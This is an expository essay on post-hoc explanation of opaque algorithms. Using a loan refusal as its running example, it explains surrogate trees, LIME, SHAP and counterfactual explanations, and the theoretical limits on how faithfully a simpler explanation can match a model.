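# Post-hoc explanation of opaque algorithms and the limits of explanation without context

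## Why a second system is asked to explain the first

A post-hoc explanation explains an algorithm's decision afterwards, using a procedure that played no part in making it. Lenders, employers and courts use algorithms that even their own staff often cannot understand, but the people affected want reasons. A common response is to leave the algorithm unchanged and add a second system to explain its decisions. The wider field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

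Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank's software estimates a 14 per cent chance that she will default, based on her income, debts, length of credit history, number of missed payments and the value of her collateral (property the bank could seize if she stopped paying). The bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

The software that produced the 14 per cent is the *primary model*, the opaque system whose decision needs explaining. Instead of writing its rules by hand, its developers supplied the records of thousands of old loans. An optimisation procedure then adjusted the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs fitted the record of who had repaid.

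### What makes an algorithm opaque

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on understanding it. Opacity therefore depends on the person, so the loan model can be opaque to the applicant and much less opaque to its developer. The definition also shows why disclosing the parameters helps so little. Developers can usually print every one, but a list of learned numbers does not help most people understand the system.

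Páez (2025) points out in *Explainability of Algorithms* that an applicant can face two different obstacles. The model may be too complex for anyone, including its designers, to understand, or the company may hide how it works for commercial reasons. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make finer distinctions. An applicant may not know that a scoring model exists, may know of it but not how it works, or may obtain the source code but lack the training to read it. Selbst and Barocas argue that none of these problems is unique to machine learning, and they are surely right, since lenders could keep their rules secret long before they used trained models.

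What does set machine learning apart, on their account, is a pair of properties that people tend to run together. One is inscrutability, where the rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can take them in by inspection. Their test is whether a person can run the model in her head and say what it would do with a given input. Four mathematical properties make that easier or harder:

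- Linearity: each extra thousand of debt adds the same amount to the output.
- Monotonicity: more debt always pushes the output in the same direction, even if by varying amounts.
- Continuity: a small change in debt never produces a sudden jump.
- Dimensionality, the number of inputs: people can picture a relationship among two or three variables on a graph, and nobody can picture one among two hundred.

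The other property is nonintuitiveness, which means that a reader can follow the rule but cannot make sense of why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat for breakfast. Such a rule might be short, but readers would still be baffled about why fruit should predict which shoes someone will buy.

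This opacity is partly a choice. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the three reasons organisations usually give for it: that people would game a system they understood, that disclosure would give away trade secrets, and that the algorithm is technically beyond human understanding. New York City's education officials, for instance, have used the first two to avoid telling parents how the school admissions lottery works.

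Cofone and Strandburg think all three grounds are weaker than they sound. Disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only if the model's criteria are loose proxies for what the lender cares about, and applicants can change the disclosed characteristics, find it worthwhile to do so, and can thereby improve their scores without improving their true eligibility. A borrower who reads the criteria and pays down her debts is therefore not gaming the model. Trade secrecy does little for innovation where a public agency has already paid a contractor to build the system. Technical inscrutability results from the organisation's own choice of algorithm. They accept that simpler models sometimes perform worse, by an amount that varies, but hold that the loss is often small, and that an organisation can disclose its objectives and training data even when nobody can follow the model itself.

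### What people want from a reason

Selbst and Barocas find three motives behind the demand for explanations. Some believe everyone is owed an explanation simply as a person. The psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice gives this view some support. He found that people may accept a proceeding as fair, even when they lose, if it treats them with respect. Others want an explanation they can act on, such as an applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again. Still others want to see the basis of a decision so that they can argue about whether it is acceptable.

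American credit law draws on at least the last two. A lender who refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace two purposes behind these notices, which are to help applicants correct errors and improve their position, and to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to give reasons are less likely to act on bad ones.

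People who rely on a model's output also want explanations. David Ferrucci led the IBM team that built Watson, the computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. "I need an explanation. I wanted to be able to critique it," he told the news site Axios for *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017). He did not want to answer for a decision made on a computer's advice without knowing the basis for that advice.

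### Norvig's proposal

Axios contrasted Ferrucci with Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, who had spoken in Sydney on 22 June 2017. Computerworld reported the talk in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. Norvig started from the view that people are poor at explaining themselves. Citing cognitive psychologists, he said that when you ask someone for the reasons behind a decision, "you're not really getting at the decision process". In his account, the person decides first and produces an explanation when asked, and it may not be true.

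Norvig then suggested that machine learning might end up working the same way, with engineers training one system to get the answer and another to take the first system's input and generate an explanation. In the loan example, the second system would receive the applicant's file and the refusal and write her a letter. This second system is the *secondary model*, or explainer, and its letter is a post-hoc explanation.

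Norvig's sentence doesn't specify how much the explainer can see. It might see only the file and the outcome, or also the numbers the primary model computes internally to produce its output. Computerworld mentioned a system of the second kind, from the University of California and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, which put an image-recognition model's outputs into words. Its developers acknowledged that even with this access, the explanations "do not necessarily have to align with the system's reasoning process".

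The comparison with people is looser than it looks, because a person who explains her own choice may get it wrong, but she is the one who made it. The explainer in Norvig's arrangement is separate software with its own training, and it can learn about the primary model only from evidence. The statistician Roger Peng also raised an obvious objection within weeks. In *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017), he asked why, if a second, explainable model can predict the outcome, we shouldn't use it in place of the first.

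Norvig did not think explanations would be enough, and gave the example of a bank that turns down a loan applicant and tells him he lacked collateral. That might be the real reason, or the decision-maker might have disliked the colour of his skin, and the applicant "can't tell from that explanation". The same is true whether a human or a machine made the decision. Shanklin and colleagues see the same danger in American credit notices, where a lender could report an innocuous reason when the actual one was a protected characteristic.

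Norvig's remedy was to look at many decisions together, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Suppose that, among applicants with the same collateral for the same size of loan, the bank refuses 10 in 100 from one religious group and 30 in 100 from another. Collateral cannot account for the difference, even if every refusal letter cited it. Income or missed payments might, so a careful check would also compare applicants with similar incomes and payment histories.

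Cofone and Strandburg turn a similar idea into a legal mechanism based on a system's error profile, meaning how its error rates differ across groups of people. A lender makes one kind of error when it refuses somebody who would have repaid and another when it approves somebody who then defaults. Where errors fall very unevenly, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the lender must disclose more, unless it can rebut the presumption. They argue that publishing error rates reveals little to rivals or would-be cheats. However, a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate that part of the profile.

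Checking decisions in bulk can also show that the bank treats one group worse without settling what happened in an individual applicant's case. Norvig wanted evidence about both the group and the individual. In a later interview, the AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig*, he retold the loan story and described explanation as one of several tools for establishing trust, along with testing. He also said he would prefer a conversation to a single statement, so that the applicant could ask what would have happened if her circumstances had been different.

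### A letter about collateral

Suppose the explainer writes, "We refused your application because your collateral was too low." That sentence can be good in some ways and bad in others.

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the primary model computes. A rough check is to raise the collateral in the applicant's file to that of a typical successful applicant, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the estimate falls from 14 per cent to 8, the letter cited a factor that mattered, but if it falls only to 13.9, then even a reasonable-sounding letter is unfaithful.

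An explanation's *plausibility* is how reasonable it sounds. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Most readers know that lenders care about collateral, so the letter would convince them before anyone had looked at the model.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) worry about a case close to Norvig's proposal, in which a separate text generator learns from examples of written explanations to explain another model's outputs. The generator is trained to produce text that resembles those examples, which does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Readers cannot check faithfulness by judging whether an explanation seems right because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the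 model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, so anyone who looks hard enough will nearly always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and over what range of inputs.

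The letter can also fail in a way that neither word describes. The applicant may have missed two payments because she was in hospital, but the model's input has a field only for the number of missed payments, not the reason. That reason is an example of *context*, meaning facts that bear on the decision, or on how its data arose, but that nobody gave to the primary model.

A *justification* gives the reasons why a decision is right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes it from an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to the decision, but counts the explanation as one part of the justification. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) separates the two further, arguing that how people reach a decision is largely separate from how they defend it, and that courts accept this without difficulty. People expect a judgment to give the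 facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, not a report of the judge's mood or which neurons fired. On this view, the bank could justify its refusal by showing that its lending policy requires collateral worth 60 per cent of the loan and that the applicant's was worth only 40 per cent. That argument could be sound even if collateral had hardly affected the model's estimate, in which case it would justify the refusal without faithfully explaining the model.

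### Three things the applicant may be asking

The question "Why did you refuse me?" is therefore ambiguous. Selbst and Barocas distinguish between what a model's rules are, why the rules are what they are, and whether they are defensible. The later sections examine which of these questions a second system can answer.

The applicant may be asking what the model computed. She would then want to know which of her details raised the estimate, by how much, and what change would have brought it under 10 per cent. The answers lie in how the model's output depends on its inputs, and she needs them if she means to apply again.

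She may be asking why the bank's data led the model to compute that result. Suppose low collateral raised her risk score because borrowers with low collateral defaulted more often in the old records. Low collateral may be a real sign of risk, or the bank may have accepted it mainly in one town during those years, and the town's largest employer closed. The model's parameters could be the same in both cases. Selbst and Barocas conclude that to know why a model has the rules it has, people must examine how its developers built it, including the choices that left no trace in it.

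Or she may be asking whether the refusal was right, which depends on law, on the bank's own policy and on what lenders owe to applicants. Selbst and Barocas think that people usually get from a description of a decision to a verdict on it by intuition. They hear "low collateral", think it sounds like a proper reason for refusing a loan, and look no further. Intuition works well enough for reasons that are plainly good or plainly outrageous, but it helps little with a pattern that is reliable and merely strange. Finding such patterns is much of what makes machine learning valuable to lenders.

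One of these questions can have a true answer while another has a bad one. Suppose the model refused her because of the two missed payments, an explainer reports this accurately, and borrowers who miss payments do default more often. If it was another customer with the same name who missed those payments, the bank should still have given her the loan.

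## How a second model is fitted to an opaque one

The easiest way for an explainer to get evidence about the primary model is to query it. Anyone with access to the bank's software can enter an invented applicant, read the estimate, change one number and run it again. Four well-known methods rely on such queries. They differ in which invented applicants they submit and in what they produce from the results: a flowchart, a short list of weights, a division of the estimate among the inputs, or a similar applicant whom the bank would have accepted.

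### A decision tree that imitates the model

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that developers fit to reproduce the primary model's outputs. A global surrogate covers every possible input. It is usually a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as "Has she missed two or more payments?" that ends in a prediction.

To build a surrogate tree, a developer runs many applicants through the primary model, records its answers and trains the tree on them. The tree therefore learns to predict the model's decisions, not borrowers' behaviour. If the model refuses people who would have repaid, a good surrogate refuses them too. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) fits a small tree to a model that classifies the points of a network, and accordingly treats any disagreement between the two as a defect of the tree. Researchers call the share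 of inputs on which the tree and the model agree *fidelity*, which is one measurable part of faithfulness.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave an early algorithm for this in the mid-1990s, called TREPAN. It starts with a trained neural network (a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums) and the examples that trained it. It then works as follows:

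1. TREPAN runs every training example through the network and replaces the original label with the network's answer.
2. It searches for the question that best separates the examples the network accepts from those it rejects. A question can take the form "Do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
3. It divides the examples according to their answers and looks for a new question on each branch.
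4. It stops splitting a branch once the network almost certainly gives the same answer to everyone on it, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

TREPAN grows the branch with the highest score first. The score is the share of examples that reach the branch, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree still disagrees with the network. If 40 per cent of applicants reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10 per cent of them, the branch scores 0.04. TREPAN grows it before a branch that 10 per cent of applicants reach, with disagreement on 30 per cent of them, because that branch scores 0.03.

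Ordinary tree-building runs short of examples as the tree gets deeper, since 1,000 old loans leave only about 60 on each branch after four even splits. TREPAN's main advance was that it could generate more applicants who met a branch's conditions and label them with the network's predictions. Craven and Shavlik had it use at least 1,000 examples to choose each split, and limited each tree to 15 splits. TREPAN draws each value separately from the range in the training data, so a generated applicant may combine a tiny income with an enormous loan.

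On four data sets, the trees made the same prediction as their networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test cases. The results are also relevant to Peng's question of why anyone would keep the opaque model once a readable one can predict the outcome. On heart disease, the network was right 84.5 per cent of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8 per cent, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data 71 per cent. Across the four data sets, switching from the network to its TREPAN tree would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points. Some lenders might accept that loss for a model they could read.

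A single fidelity figure for the whole tree can obscure endpoints where the tree often disagrees with the primary model. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning over surrogate trees, therefore uses a separate fidelity for each endpoint, an estimate of how often the primary model would give the same answer there. A bank could use these estimates to decide which applicants should get a letter based on the tree.

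### LIME: a simple fit around one applicant

A tree small enough to read may still be wrong about the particular applicant who asks for an explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), a method that approximates the primary model only near a single input. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it treats the primary model as a black box and so works with any model.

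LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a document or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies of the input with randomly chosen words removed or patches greyed out, runs each copy through the opaque model and records the output. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

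The formal statement is:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the primary model, $x$ is the input to explain, and $G$ is a family of simple models. LIME looks for the member $g$ with the lowest total of two penalties. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation with more than $K$ features, so it acts as a strict limit on length. $\mathcal{L}$ penalises errors:

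$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In this sum, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of switches, and $D$ is its distance from the original. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, while one twice as far away gets 0.02. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore determines what counts as near. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide to explanation methods from Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as an unsolved problem and notes that small changes in scale can lead to very different explanations.

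For the woman who wanted a loan, LIME might produce "missed payments, +5 points; low collateral, +3; income, −1". The first two raised her estimated risk and the third lowered it.

Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. LIME listed the words, but a human reader had to recognise them as headers.

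Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the switches may not be able to express what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding patches of the picture will not reveal that it relies on the tint, because the tint is everywhere. Second, if the model's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Researchers are still working on the second problem, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a more flexible one.

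### SHAP: dividing up a score

LIME's weights need not add up to the model's output, and they depend on settings chosen by hand. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method without those two faults. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution depends on who else is there, so the rule averages it over all possible groups of colleagues. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the employees and its output as the profit.

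Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1, where higher is better, using only income and debt. One applicant scores 0.9 with both known. Her score is 0.4 with neither known, 0.6 with only her income known, and 0.3 with only her debt known.

If the lender learns her income first, the score rises by 0.2, and her debt then adds 0.3. If it learns her debt first, the score falls by 0.1, and her income then adds 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4 and debt contributes (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Together they account for the rise of 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9.

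Debt's contribution of 0.1 is an average of a harmful effect and a helpful one. The borrower's debt looks worrying on its own, but alongside her income it might suggest that she manages credit well. A letter stating that her debt slightly raised her score would be correct but would leave out these opposing effects.

For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

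$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already known, and $v(S)$ is the score when only that group is known. The term in square brackets is the change in score when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, every fraction is one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions. The shares, plus the starting score, must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other inputs are known, its share must not fall.

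The number of groups doubles with each extra input, from 4 here to 32 for the bank's five inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore tries a sample of groups and estimates the shares with a weighted linear fit, much like LIME's, except that the weights come from the theory. With five inputs, each group of one or four known inputs gets a weight of 0.2, and each group of two or three gets about 0.07. Chen and colleagues also describe versions for specific types of model, such as collections of decision trees, which run faster because they use the model's internal structure.

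### What stands in for a missing fact

The example assumed that the lender could compute a score without knowing the applicant's income. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so whoever sets up SHAP must decide what to substitute for it.

The simplest option is a fixed value, or baseline, such as zero. Chen and colleagues use a linear model of height, weight and gender to show how arbitrary this choice can be. If the developer codes men as 0, a man's gender gets a score of zero. If the developer codes men as 1 and adjusts the model so that its outputs stay the same, his gender gets a score of −10. An average baseline removes that problem, but it compares him with somebody who is half male and half female.

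Developers more often fill the blank with the values of many real people and average the results. The answer then depends on which people they choose. The small lender could use everyone who applied or only those it approved. With illustrative figures for the approved group, the same applicant and the same model give:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
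| Score with neither known | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Score with income only | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Score with debt only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Income's share** | **0.4** | **0.05** |
| **Debt's share** | **0.1** | **0.15** |

Income matters most in one column and debt in the other, but both columns are correct. One explains why she scored higher than applicants in general, and the other explains why she scored higher than people the lender approved. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that, in general, changing the comparison group changes the quantity being estimated, so the two results are not estimates of the same true answer.

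The effect also appears with real credit data. *Do not explain without context* (2021) computed SHAP scores for one borrower against all applicants, then against only those who had defaulted, and then against only those who had repaid. The importance of the inputs changed with the group. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person receiving the explanation should choose the group to match the comparison she has in mind. According to *RelShap* (2026), existing methods typically use the training data instead, so the explanation compares an applicant with whoever is in the bank's old records.

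For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, the SHAP score of an input is its weight in the model multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average, so the score depends on the group. A borrower whose debt equals the group's average gets a score of zero for debt, however large its weight in the model.

Another choice is whether the substitute values should be consistent with the inputs that are kept. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) gives loan amount and monthly repayment as an example of correlated inputs. If SHAP keeps an applicant's large loan and fills in repayments from random borrowers, some of the averaged scores will be for people with large loans and very small repayments. The alternative, known as the conditional version, takes repayments only from people with similar loans. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP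 this way but suggested random filling as an approximation because the conditional version is hard to compute. Cickovic and Serafino, who review models at the Bank of England, still consider the conditional version largely impractical for routine use.

The conditional version can also give a non-zero score to an input the model ignores, because an unused input can carry information about a used one. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and the conditional version gave all seven non-zero scores. If a lender's model uses income but ignores postcode, learning an applicant's postcode still changes the best guess about her income, and so about the model's output. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses postcodes. Random filling gives an unused input a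 score of zero, so it is better suited to an applicant who wants to know what the model computed.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that these differences make the uniqueness result meaningless. The theorem picks out one way of dividing up the numbers $v(S)$, but it does not determine how to get those numbers from a model. Their argument seems right. In practice, there are many ways to get them, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent an absent input. The user of the method must also choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the most important input, and even whether an input's effect was positive or negative, could change depending on whether the explanation was of a model's probability or its final yes-or-no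 decision.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest applicant who would have succeeded

Unlike these methods, a *counterfactual explanation* directly identifies what would have got the applicant the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he earned £45,000.

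The method needs the applicant's file $x$, a target output $y'$ and a way of measuring distance $d$. It searches for an altered file $x'$ that solves:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term measures how far the altered file's output is from the target, and $d$ measures how much the file has changed. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term. The program finds the best $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. The search changes the applicant's file while keeping the model's parameters fixed, which is the reverse of training.

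Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance like this:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, a measure of how much that input usually varies. If it is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, raising income by £12,000 counts as a distance of 1.2, and cutting debt by £6,000 counts as 1.5. If either change would secure the loan, the search selects the income increase, although it involves twice as much money. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the resulting explanation short.

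Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then asked what inputs would have given each student an average prediction, and the answers depended heavily on the distance measure. For a white student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. The measure above left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

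For the two black students in the same table, the counterfactual included changing their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, but this did not show that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs on which a decision depends.

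They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points, because a single suggestion may be useless to someone who cannot change the input it names. The search varies each input independently of the others, so it may also give bad advice where changing one input would change another.

### Which methods people use now

SHAP has become the most common of the four for tabular data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call Shapley values the "de facto standard" for *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. *XAI-Arena* (2026) selects five widely used methods. Three of them are SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, and the other two summarise a model's average behaviour. None of the five is a global surrogate tree.

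Medical research shows the same preference. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 22 studies that used an explanation method, with a marked rise in 2025. Of these, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. SHAP was also the most common method in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), with 17 studies. These counts don't measure how often researchers explain their models. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covered 169 studies, and only 16 reported any method of explanation.

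Banks describe something similar, but less precisely. In 2025, the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. According to its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most of the banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, partly by measuring how much each input contributes. But the banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice.

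### What the methods have to work with

All four methods can run on queries alone, but they need different kinds of output from the model. TREPAN needs only the model's decision on each invented applicant. LIME and SHAP can divide any numerical output among the inputs. Despite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", the bank's software usually needs to look inside the model to run the counterfactual search, though the applicant doesn't. The search runs efficiently on neural networks because a program can use the network's parameters to calculate how the output will respond to a slight change in each input.

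Most of the methods also use records of other people as a source of typical values. TREPAN uses them to generate artificial applicants, SHAP to fill in missing values, and the counterfactual search to measure how much each input varies. TREPAN even overwrites the original labels, so its tree is not trained on which borrowers repaid.

None of the four methods uses the history of the training data, such as how the bank collected its records or whom it left out. With the same parameters and table of inputs, each would give the applicant the same explanation whether low collateral was a real sign of risk or only looked like one because the town had lost its largest employer.

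The methods do not use the meaning of the inputs either, and treat column headings only as labels. If the bank renamed the collateral column "shoe size", every number would stay the same, but the letter would tell the applicant that her shoe size was too low.

These explanation methods also don't take the purpose of the decision as an input. If the bank used the 14 per cent estimate to set people's interest rates instead of refusing them, a SHAP or LIME explanation of that estimate would stay the same. Someone at the bank would, however, have to give the counterfactual search a new target.

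## How closely a simpler explanation can match the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, developed Peng's idea of just using the readable model into an argument against post-hoc explanation. If the readable model always gives the same answer as the original, the bank no longer needs the original. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong whenever the two differ, so one that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Rudin thinks that people who cannot tell which answers are wrong should trust neither model.

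The 10 per cent figure is less damaging than it sounds because the bank can run both models on the applicant's file and hold back the letter if their answers differ. The harder problem is that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both inputs are correlated with race, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using a rule about race. Its explanation to a defendant would then be that the software flagged him because he was black.

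Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She prefers to call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

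### Accurate statements that replace nothing

Rudin's argument depends on the explanation being a model itself, with an answer for every applicant. Many explanations cover much less. Suppose the bank writes, "With £5,000 less debt, your estimate would have been 9 per cent." This may be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running its model once. But it cannot replace the model, because nobody could use it to assess the next applicant. A partial explanation can therefore be accurate without making the original model unnecessary.

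Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. She shows a photograph of a dog with the regions that mattered to an image classifier highlighted. The highlighting looks essentially the same whether it is meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky or why it might show a transverse flute. It shows which pixels mattered but not how the classifier used them.

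Researchers can build a predictor from many lists of feature scores, although a single list doesn't predict anything by itself. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) plots each feature's scores against its values across many people, draws a curve through the averages, and adds up the curves. The sum gives a prediction for new people, so Peng's question applies to SHAP and LIME as well as to surrogate trees.

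### What simplicity costs

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rao measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If $f$ is the model, $g$ is the explanation and $c$ is a fixed constant, then:

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x)\neq g(x)\ \text{for at least one input } x$$

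Suppose $g$ matched $f$ on every input. The short program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $f$ would be no more complex than $g$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ is simpler.

This result is weaker than it may seem. The two functions might differ on only one input, which could describe an applicant who will never exist. The theorem also concerns the length of the shortest possible program, not the size of the model the bank built. A network with a million parameters might compute something that ten lines of code could compute. There is no general method for calculating $K$, so a bank could not rely on the theorem to show that its own model has no simple equivalent.

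Rao also shows that explaining part of a model is never harder than explaining all of it. An explanation that fits the model across all inputs fits it at least as well near one applicant, so for a given limit on complexity, the smallest achievable worst-case error near that applicant is no larger than the smallest achievable over all inputs.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, examine what happens when someone takes an explanation from one region to another. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all solve versions of one problem:

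$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Each method searches for the simple model $g$ that best matches $f$ on altered copies of the applicant's file $x_0$. The methods differ in the distribution $Z$ of the random changes $\xi$ used to make the copies, and in the penalty $\ell$ for a mismatch. Some compare the outputs of $g$ and $f$, and others compare their slopes.

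Suppose a model's estimate of risk rises by one percentage point for each £1,000 of debt up to £20,000, and then stays level. A straight line fitted to applicants with debts below £20,000 matches the model perfectly, but at £40,000 the same line is 20 points too high. Any straight line for the whole range from zero to £40,000 is wrong by at least 5 points somewhere.

The 5 points are the distance between the model and the family of straight lines. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least this distance. This is because every straight line differs from the model by at least that much at some point, and any neighbourhood containing that point includes the error. So nobody can identify the best explanation without first specifying the range of applicants it should cover. If the model is itself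 a straight line, the distance is zero and the theorem sets no limit on how closely an explanation can match it. Han and colleagues use that case as a basic test, in which a method that fits straight lines should recover the model.

### When a feature score is no better than a guess

Even with the neighbourhood fixed, feature scores may not provide the information an applicant wants. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider scores with two properties. Completeness is the SHAP condition that the scores add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the comparison group's average. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Both SHAP and integrated gradients have these properties. Integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from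 a reference input to the applicant's.

Take a model that uses only debt, and a comparison group whose members all owe £30,000. Here are two possible versions of it:

| Debt | Estimate from model A | Estimate from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £9,000 | 13% | 15% |
| £10,000 (the applicant) | 14% | 14% |
| £11,000 | 15% | 13% |
| £30,000 (the comparison group) | 9% | 9% |
| **Score for debt** | **+5** | **+5** |

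Completeness requires the score to be 14 − 9 = 5 in both cases. Under model A the applicant should pay off £1,000 of debt, but under model B doing so would raise her estimated risk, and she cannot tell from the score which model is being used.

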